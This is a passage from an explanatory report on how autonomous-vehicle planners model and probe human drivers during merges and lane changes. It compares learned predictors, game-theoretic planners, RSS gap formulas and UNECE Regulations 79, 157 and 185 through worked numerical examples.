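In this example with invented figures, a driver is attentive with probability 0.7. An attentive driver slows down after the nudge 80% of the time, and an inattentive one happens to slow down 10% of the time.

| What the car does | What the driver does | Probability that the driver is attentive |
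|---|---|---|
| Edges over | Slows down | 0.95 |
| Edges over | Holds speed | 0.34 |
| Stays in its lane | Holds speed | 0.70 |

The last row assumes that both kinds of driver are equally likely to hold their speed if nothing happens, so the car learns nothing by waiting.

Probing is risky because the car uses up room before it knows whether the driver will respond. The danger is greatest with a driver who hasn't noticed the car, which is the kind of driver the probe is meant to detect. An attentive driver may overreact and brake in front of someone else. Before probing, the planner has to show that the car could still move back or slow down after the worst response.

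Chen and colleagues measured part of this risk. Ten licensed drivers used a driving simulator, acting as aggressive drivers in half their runs and as conservative ones in the other half. One of the researchers drove the other car carefully. From the 160 runs, Chen and colleagues built two simulated drivers, one aggressive and one conservative. They also recorded which actions the researcher had taken in which situations.

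Their planner gives the self-driving car a bonus for actions that should reveal the driver's type. In the guided version, it multiplies the bonus by a factor that depends on *n*, the number of times the careful researcher took the same action in the same kind of situation:

> factor = (0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n)

If the researcher never demonstrated this way of probing, the factor is about 0.01 and the car has almost no incentive to use it. After five demonstrations, the factor is about 0.5.

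The tests covered lane changes, merges and intersections, with 200 runs for each scenario. Chen and colleagues counted a near miss whenever the cars would have collided within 1 second at their current speeds. When the car started with plenty of room or at a low speed, it reached its goal sooner by probing than by waiting, and fewer than 2% of runs had a near miss.

Unguided probing caused many near misses when it started close to the human's car and at high speed. In the intersection scenario, the near-miss rate was higher than 35%, a figure that Chen and colleagues take from an old study of filmed city traffic. Guided probing led to significantly fewer near misses because the car often waited instead of probing. A simple rule of always probing for the first two steps also caused many near misses.

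None of the runs ended in a collision, but every simulated driver was either aggressive or conservative. The tests left out inattentive drivers, with whom probing could be most dangerous. The tests do show that the same nudge can be almost harmless at one distance and risky at another.

Chen and colleagues also assume that a driver's intention stays the same throughout an encounter. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), whose simulations showed advantages over passive learning, likewise treats the human as unchanging. On a real road, the nudge may change what the driver wants. Someone who would have let a signalling car in may decide to close the gap once that car starts to push over.

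### Trusting the model less when it fails

Comparing a forecast with what the driver is already doing uses up no room. The comparison can build on the noisily rational model that Kwon and colleagues tested. For an action whose value to the driver is *Q*, that model gives

> probability of an action ∝ exp(β × Q)

The parameter β is the same as θ in the earlier formula for a cautious driver. A planner can also treat it as a measure of how far to trust the driver model, because a higher β makes the forecast follow the model more closely.

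Suppose that, under the model, yielding is worth 2 points more to the driver than not yielding. With β = 2, the probability of yielding is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.98. With β = 0.2, it is e⁰·⁴ / (e⁰·⁴ + 1) = 0.60. The planner initially assigns equal probability to both values of β, so its overall forecast probability of yielding is 0.79.

The driver then fails to yield. This had a probability of 0.02 under the high value and 0.40 under the low one, so Bayes' rule moves about 0.96 of the probability to the low value. The new forecast is

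> 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62

Because this planner updates β, it now estimates a 38% chance of another refusal and can call off the merge. With β fixed at 2, the estimate would still be 2%.

A second refusal lowers the forecast probability of yielding only to 0.60, and further refusals cannot take it any lower. The planner can reduce its confidence in its model of the driver, but it has no alternative account of what the driver wants. It needs a third possibility, a driver for whom staying ahead is better by 2 points, with β = 2. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, a single refusal lowers the forecast to about 0.20.

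The software also has to decide when a driver has refused to yield. A driver who is going to brake may do nothing for the first second. If the software takes ten readings in that second and counts each as a separate refusal, it will give almost no weight to a model that was right. The car would then abandon merges that would have worked. Real evidence may also arrive too late to act on, as it did in Zoox's Las Vegas crash.

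*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a safety monitor, which checks whether the human could do anything that would lead to a collision. A traditional monitor checks every physically possible action. This one estimates how rational the driver is and how the two drivers influence each other, then rules out actions that don't fit those estimates. When a driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the monitor checks a wider range of actions again.

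In the earlier example of a lane change at 25 m/s, a driver who speeds up gains 20 m on the self-driving car over 4 seconds, while one who holds 28 m/s gains 12 m. A monitor that rules out acceleration can therefore approve a gap 8 m shorter. If the driver does speed up, that gap is 8 m too short.

Tian and colleagues report that their monitor made interactions safe and efficient in simulation, and that it was less conservative than traditional methods on recordings of real traffic. The second result concerns unnecessary caution rather than crashes, because the people in the recordings could not react to the simulated self-driving car.

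### When the recorded driver had already made room

Many newer driver models are neural networks that forecast what other drivers will do if the self-driving car follows a particular plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes one way to train them. The network learns from recorded traffic and receives some vehicles' future paths as an extra input. It learns, for example, how the driver behind moved in recordings where the car in front merged. On the road, the planner supplies one of its candidate paths instead.

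A human driver who wants to change lanes watches the car behind and often completes the move only if a space opens. The recorded path therefore contains information about the driver behind, since a completed merge means there was probably room. A self-driving car's candidate path contains no such information, because the planner generated it.

In another invented example, a network learns from 100 recorded encounters. In 50 of them, the driver behind leaves room for reasons of their own, and the other car merges in 45. In the remaining 50, the driver behind leaves no room at first, and the other car pushes in only 5 times. One of the 5 drivers behind then yields. There is therefore room in 46 of the 50 merges, so the network learns that drivers make room for a merging car 92% of the time.

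Suppose a self-driving car merges in all 100 encounters. In 50 of them, the driver was already leaving room. If 10 of the other 50 drivers yield, the car finds room in 60% of encounters, but the true rate of yielding among drivers who weren't already making room is 20%. The network treats the room as an effect of merging when it was a cause, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct the error.

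A related mistake is to assume that the self-driving car caused every change in another driver's behaviour. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) makes this assumption deliberately. Its method predicts what a driver would do if the self-driving car were absent and attributes any departure from that prediction to the car. The paper acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but describes the simplification as useful. The assumption could be dangerous in a queue, where a driver who brakes for the traffic ahead may close the gap again as soon as that traffic moves.

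Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka call the problem "overly confident anticipation" in the title of a 2022 paper, cited in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023). It can affect black-box models as well as theory-of-mind ones. Most black-box models in the Berkeley simulation expected too little response from the human, but a network trained on many successful merges can expect too much.

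### Planners from 2025 and 2026

In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine a neural network's forecasts with a game and let the car adjust how much it relies on the game. The network predicts five possible paths for each nearby vehicle, without considering the self-driving car's plan. The planner creates 128 candidate paths for its own car. It then goes through the road users in turn, giving more weight to paths that score well against what everyone else seems likely to do, and repeats this ten times.

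The size of each adjustment depends on *c*, the planner's confidence that the game describes the driver in question:

> new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

After each movement, the software compares the driver's position with the game's forecast and the network's original forecast. It raises *c* if the game's forecast was closer and lowers it if the network's was. When *c* reaches zero, the planner goes back to the network's forecast.

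This measures only which forecast is better, and both may be poor. Suppose the game predicted braking and missed the driver's position by 2 m, while the network predicted a steady speed and missed by 0.5 m. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, *c* drops from 0.5 to 0.13. The drop correctly favours the network, but the driver may have been speeding up, which neither forecast included.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner with and without this confidence estimate. The estimate improved the time-to-collision score, especially in 30 difficult lane-change scenes, but the scores for collisions, progress and comfort did not change consistently. The test therefore supports the claim that allowing for doubt about the model keeps cars further from a collision, but not that it prevents collisions.

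In another of their tests, the game made the car much faster but slightly less safe, because the car counted on other drivers. Before the first round of adjustments, the car chose very cautious paths and scored 47 out of 100 for progress. After one round, it scored 87, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 99.3 to 98.0 and its time-to-collision score fell from 97.5 to 94.6. Nine more rounds recovered at least half of the loss in the collision-avoidance score but little of the loss in the time-to-collision score.

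In the lane-change scenes, the planner scored higher overall, with 70.0 against 63.4 for a planner that chose from similar paths but assumed everyone would keep a constant speed. In randomly selected scenes, it scored lower, with 86.5 against 89.5. In both cases, a neural network that imitates human traffic simulated the other road users.

In August 2026, a second group published a planner that more directly addresses the problem of overestimating how much other drivers will yield. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that forecasts based on the car's own plan tend to assume that others will give way, which can make the car too aggressive. Their planner still uses such forecasts, but it generates several possible responses to each type of candidate path, calculates a collision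 probability from all of them, and adds a heavy penalty if that probability exceeds a limit.

In the example with 100 encounters, such a planner would still account for the 8% chance that the driver won't make room, although that figure is too low.

Mustafa and colleagues compared five versions of the planner on a slip road where another car was approaching. They ran each version 20 times, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

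| How the planner forecasts the other driver | Collisions | Time to merge | Distance to the other car after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several responses to each candidate path | 0% | 8.3 s | 7.0 m |
| The same, but with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 7.8 m |
| Only the most likely response to each path | 20% | 7.5 s | 7.7 m |
| Responses to the car's previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s | 7.1 m |
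| Without regard to the car's plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 14.8 m |

The three middle versions collided more often than the one that ignored its own influence, as expected if they overstated how much human drivers would yield. But these percentages represent between two and five collisions. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would complete 20 runs without a collision about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the new version is safe.

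The new planner merged more assertively and saved about 3 seconds compared with the most cautious version, but it left the other driver about half as much room. The cars were moving at only about 2.5 m/s, which leaves far more time to test a driver's intentions than there would be on a motorway.

The researchers also tested merges into an adjacent lane, where the new planner succeeded 75% of the time and the others between 37.5% and 62.5%. These figures need checking, because the researchers report 20 runs, and 37.5% of 20 is not a whole number.

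### Better forecasts or more paths to choose from

A planner can use a good forecast only if one of its candidate paths takes advantage of it. Distelzweig and colleagues' earlier study of perfect forecasts included a scene that required several lane changes in a row. Four neural-network planners each produced 15 candidate paths for this scene, but none of the paths included a lane change, so no forecast of the driver in the next lane could have made them merge.

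The researchers then kept a simple planner's constant-speed forecasts and gave it a wider variety of paths to choose from. Its score on 80 difficult scenes rose from 42.0 with 15 paths to 63.7 with 60. When they instead gave it 60 paths that all followed the current lane, it scored 43.0. In that test, the range of available manoeuvres mattered more than the number of paths.

In ordinary driving, the simple planner needed some forecast of where other vehicles were going, but more accurate forecasts made little difference. In 1,118 scenes where other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, it scored 41.1 without forecasts, 92.8 with constant-speed forecasts and 93.8 with perfect ones.

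In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig and colleagues report that constant-speed forecasts predicted the next 0.1 seconds more accurately than their neural network did. Some of this success may come from the simulators, because the difficult scenes used vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which behave more predictably than people. The network's disadvantage was smaller when the simulated traffic behaved more like human drivers. A tenth of a second is also too short to reveal whether a driver will make room.

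## Fixed rules for how much room to leave

A self-driving car could follow a fixed rule for how large a gap to leave instead of predicting what the driver in the next lane will do. Such a rule still contains a driver model, because its writers set the gap by assuming how soon the driver behind will react and how hard that driver will brake, and they use the same assumptions for everyone.

Two published rules are based on very different assumptions. If a self-driving car at 25 m/s moves in ahead of a human driver at 28 m/s, one rule requires a gap of about 28 m and the other, with plausible settings, about 102 m. The 15 m gap in the earlier worked example is too short under both rules. These distances come from formulas, and no crash data show how many collisions either rule would prevent.

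### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance technology. They argued that test driving cannot prove a car safe enough, because showing that it causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, so that engineers could prove that a car obeys them.

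The main formula gives the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction. It covers a case in which the front car brakes hard while the driver behind is still accelerating:

> distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear driver's reaction time. During that time the rear driver accelerates at no more than *a*, and afterwards brakes at no less than b_r. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its driver reacts. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

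Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. Suppose that the human reacts in 1 second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the self-driving car ahead might brake at 8 m/s². The distance for the merge is then

> 28 + 1 + 30² / 8 − 25² / 16 ≈ 102 m

This driver model is pessimistic about how people brake but optimistic about their attention, because it has every driver braking after one second.

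The same distance determines who has to give way in a cut-in. Under RSS, two cars are in danger only when they are too close both along the road and across it. If they were already too close along the road and one then moves sideways towards the other, that car has to stop moving sideways. A self-driving car that pushed into a 15 m gap would therefore break the rule. If it moved in 110 m ahead and the gap later shrank below the safe distance, the driver behind would have to brake.

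Even when another driver breaks the rule, a car must still avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. To plan how to do this, it uses a second, much simpler driver model, in which the other vehicle keeps its present acceleration, or stops if it is braking.

### The duty to be visible

RSS also requires a car to allow for others who can't fully see it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls out from behind a parked bus into the path of an approaching driver. Even if the car enters the lane far enough ahead to satisfy the distance formula, they don't consider this safe, because the car did not make sure the driver could see it. They would limit a hidden vehicle's sideways speed to give other drivers time to notice it. The approaching driver may in turn assume that nothing will shoot out from behind the bus.

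This comes closer to modelling a driver's field of view than the Berkeley planner did, but it accounts only for obstructions. In the formal definition, two road users can see each other as soon as nothing blocks the line between them. A driver looking at a phone therefore counts as having seen the car, and the one-second reaction time starts.

### The UN lane-change rule

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which countries agree on common vehicle regulations. Regulation 79 includes rules for a driver-assistance function that changes lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The driver must keep holding the steering wheel. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h, with a driver ready to take over.

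Regulation 79 (UNECE, 2019) requires the car to signal for 3 to 5 seconds before the lane-change manoeuvre starts, although it may start moving towards the line after 1 second. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) leaves the signalling period to national traffic rules and defines the manoeuvre as starting when a front tyre crosses the lane marking.

Both regulations use the same basic calculation for a faster vehicle approaching in the target lane:

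> distance = (v_r − v_f) × 0.4 + (v_r − v_f)² / (2 × 3) + v_f × 1

The driver behind holds their speed for 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre starts, then brakes at 3 m/s² until the speeds match. The remaining gap must then be at least the distance the merging car travels in 1 second. For the merge at 25 m/s, the car behind closes 1.2 m before braking and 1.5 m while braking, and the remaining gap is 25 m, for a total of 27.7 m.

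A reaction time of 0.4 seconds would be remarkably fast for a human, but the approaching driver has usually had some warning. Regulation 157 allows a 0.4-second reaction time only if the car has already been moving sideways for at least a second, with its sensors detecting the full width of the approaching vehicle. Otherwise the reaction time is 1.4 seconds and the required gap is 30.7 m. Either way, the driver has at least 1.4 seconds to respond to the sideways movement. The sensor condition seems to be a stand-in for whether the driver can see the car, although a driver with a clear view may not be looking.

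If the car detects no vehicle behind it, Regulation 157 says it must calculate as if one were at the limit of its rear sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car travelling at 90 km/h therefore needs sensors that reach about 96 m behind it.

Regulation 79 handles the same problem by setting a minimum speed. A car whose rear sensors reach only the required 55 m normally can't change lanes below about 85 km/h, because a vehicle arriving at 130 km/h from beyond their range would have too little room.

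The permitted gap also depends on how urgently the car needs to change lanes. Regulation 157 relaxes the figures when the car is bringing itself to a stop, for example because its driver has ignored a request to take over. If it is moving to a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the remaining gap falls to half a second and the braking limit rises to 3.7 m/s². If the car gives enough warning, the regulation also lets it assume that the driver behind starts braking immediately. The required distance in the example then falls to 13.7 m, so the car could use a 15 m gap. Drivers don't react any faster in this situation, but the regulation allows more risk to the driver behind because it may be more dangerous for the car to stay where it is.

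Regulation 157 makes very different assumptions when the self-driving car is the one behind. Suppose it is travelling at 28 m/s and a human cuts in at a steady 25 m/s. If the human's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

> 3 / (2 × 6) + 0.35 = 0.6 seconds

That is a gap of only 1.8 m. The formula corresponds to a car that starts braking after 0.35 seconds and slows at 6 m/s². It applies to an emergency the car has to handle, whereas 27.7 m is the room the car must leave when there is no emergency.

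### How the required gap changes with the assumptions

In these calculations for the same merge, changing only the assumed reaction time affects one rule far more than the other.

| Assumed reaction time | Gap under the UN formula | Gap under RSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 27.7 m | 76 m |
| 1 s | 29.5 m | 102 m |
| 1.4 s | 30.7 m | 121 m |
| 2 s | 32.5 m | 149 m |

In the UN formula, the merging car keeps its speed, so an extra second of delay adds only 3 m to the required gap, which is the distance the human gains on it in that second. Under RSS, the merging car may already be braking hard. An extra second then adds the 28 m the human travels in that time, plus the extra distance the human needs to brake after accelerating for longer.

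The assumed braking rate has an even larger effect. If the human could also brake at 8 m/s², the RSS distance with a 1-second reaction would be 46 m instead of 102 m. If that human also reacted in 0.4 seconds and didn't accelerate, the distance would be 21 m, less than the UN formula requires.

A self-driving car following another car can shorten the distance it needs by reacting faster and braking harder than a person. This doesn't help when it merges ahead of a human, because the formula then uses the human's reaction time and braking.

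UN Regulation 157 accounts for the possibility that the merging car will brake, normally limiting its braking to 2 m/s² during the lane change. If the vehicle behind ends up with too little room, the limit continues for the next 2 seconds. Both limits have an exception for imminent collisions, which is when the size of the gap matters most. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 25 m apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². A driver behind who reacts after 1 second and brakes just as hard will use all 25 m. One who brakes at 4 m/s² would need a 64 m gap.

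### Three drivers who don't match the assumptions

The next table shows how long the merging car has before contact if it holds 25 m/s and the human starts at 28 m/s and never brakes.

| Gap at the start | Human holds speed | Human accelerates at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 s | 3.2 s |
| 27.7 m (UN formula) | 9.2 s | 5 s |
| 102 m (RSS) | 34 s | 11.6 s |

A driver who has not seen the car breaks the assumptions of both rules, but the extra distance gives that driver time to notice. With the UN gap, the driver has about 9 seconds before contact, which should be enough for most lapses of attention. This time is shorter in faster traffic. For a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h, the formula requires 50 m, and an unaware driver closes that gap in 4.5 seconds. A driver who notices after 2.5 seconds could still avoid a collision by braking at about 2.8 m/s², but would use up the one-second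 gap.

A driver who speeds up to stay ahead is more dangerous. The UN gap leaves just under 8 m at the end of a 4-second lane change, and the cars collide a second later unless the self-driving car responds. Regulation 157 allows it to abandon the manoeuvre and steer back if traffic permits. RSS allows for a driver who accelerates, even at 2 m/s², but only during the reaction time. A driver who keeps accelerating after that has broken the rule and is responsible for a collision, although the merging car must still avoid it if it can.

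Neither formula covers the harm that a driver can cause by braking too hard. The 3 m/s² in the UN rule limits how much braking the merging car may make necessary, not how hard the driver behind will brake. A nervous driver might brake at 5 m/s² even when the gap is ample, and someone following 20 m behind could run into them, as in the earlier example. A larger gap probably makes this less likely, because the driver has less reason to panic.

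Under RSS, the follower would be at fault in that crash. RSS checks each pair of cars separately, and two cars at 28 m/s need to be about 92 m apart under the settings used here, so a follower at 20 m has already broken the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed their rules, but we can conclude little from this about traffic in which most people don't follow them.

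They also acknowledge a gap in how RSS assigns responsibility. In their example, a driver swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, and the vehicle behind can't avoid hitting it. The swerving driver should have braked earlier but wasn't part of the collision, so it is unclear whether that driver can be blamed. Responsibility could be similarly unclear when a merging car sets off a crash further back.

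Regulation 157 also imposes broader duties that might cover these cases. A lane change must be predictable and manageable for other road users, and the car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In situations the regulation doesn't specify, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An inattentive driver is surely foreseeable, given how many people in lane-change crashes seem not to have seen the other vehicle. Leaving 27.7 m might therefore not satisfy the regulation if the car had other signs that the driver wasn't looking. It is harder to say how far that duty extends to a follower the car can barely detect.

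### Too cautious for real traffic?

Germany criticised the Regulation 79 formula in a proposal to the UN working party on automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany argued that the formula ignores how vehicles' speeds change during the manoeuvre, and so requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic conditions. Germany wanted to let manufacturers supply their own formulas, as long as these followed the same safety principle.

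Minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs show that the working party asked Germany and the Netherlands to work on a revised version, while the UK insisted on a review of the lane-change provisions. A later proposal replaced the German one. In June 2021, the UN forum adopted a different amendment that introduced a tolerance factor for critical lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021).

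Regulation 157 partly addresses the German complaint by requiring the car to account for its own acceleration or braking when it assesses a gap. In some cases this makes little difference. If a car at 90 km/h accelerates at 1 m/s² in front of a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h, the required gap falls from 50 m to about 47 m.

Human drivers often use gaps that a self-driving car following Regulation 157 would have to refuse. When the vehicle behind is no faster than the merging car, the regulation requires a gap at least as long as the distance the vehicle behind travels in 1 second. In the Waymo recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues studied, the median speeds imply that the car behind was travelling at about 34 km/h when one human cut in front of another. The rule requires 9.4 m at that speed, and the median gap was 9.6 m, so a typical human cut-in would only just have passed. For cut-ins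 in front of the Waymo car, the rule would have required about 12 m, but the median gap was 7.6 m. These comparisons between medians are rough, and people's willingness to accept such gaps doesn't prove that the gaps are safe.

RSS is more vulnerable to this criticism. With the settings used here, a 5 m car needs at least 107 m between two vehicles, even with no room to spare in front. At 28 m/s, that is a gap of nearly 4 seconds. The UN formula requires about 33 m, or 1.2 seconds. A car using RSS with these settings would rarely be able to merge in dense traffic.

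Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this problem. They reject any rule that makes a car so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, such as one that lets a car change lanes only if everyone else can carry on uninterrupted. At a T-junction with a stop sign, they want a car without priority to be able to pull out as long as traffic on the main road can stop in time. Yet with the settings used here, their formula can be stricter than the lane-change rule they reject. If both cars are travelling at 28 m/s, the driver behind doesn't have to slow down, but the formula still requires a gap of about 92 m.

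They say the settings involve a trade-off that regulators should decide. The harder the front car is assumed to brake, the fewer real situations fall outside the assumptions, but the larger the gaps have to be. At the extreme, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 m apart at 30 m/s, so settings that require 92 m would class much of ordinary traffic as dangerous.

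Letting regulators choose the values makes the assumptions public, which is an advantage over a neural network whose assumptions nobody can read. Measurements of reaction times and braking could show what share of drivers a given setting covers, but someone would still have to decide how many drivers the rule may leave out.

### Standards and regulations since 2022

The engineering association IEEE addressed the same question in IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving should contain, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond. It doesn't set values for them. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and still require very different gaps for the same merge, as the range from 21 m to 149 m under RSS illustrates.

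UN regulators have kept adjusting their assumptions. In 2025, the forum ruled out regular lane changes under Regulation 157 on roads where the car can't both judge and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). This could matter on motorways without a speed limit, where someone may approach faster than the 160 km/h that the regulation uses for undetected vehicles. The Council of the EU listed Regulations 79 and 157 among those the forum might modify again in June 2026, so the figures from the 2019 and 2023 texts may have changed.

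At that meeting, the forum also adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers several categories of vehicle, including cars, buses and goods vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The new regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers also need a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks.

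A safety case can cover drivers whom a single formula leaves out. A manufacturer could present evidence of how its car behaves when the driver behind looks away, brakes sharply or speeds up. The approval authority would have to judge whether the manufacturer's assumptions included enough drivers of each kind, which is harder than checking whether a car left 27.7 m of room.

Authorities in different countries could reach different answers, so a guidance document is meant to help them interpret the requirements consistently and to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide. It was still a draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version as due to go before the working party that September.
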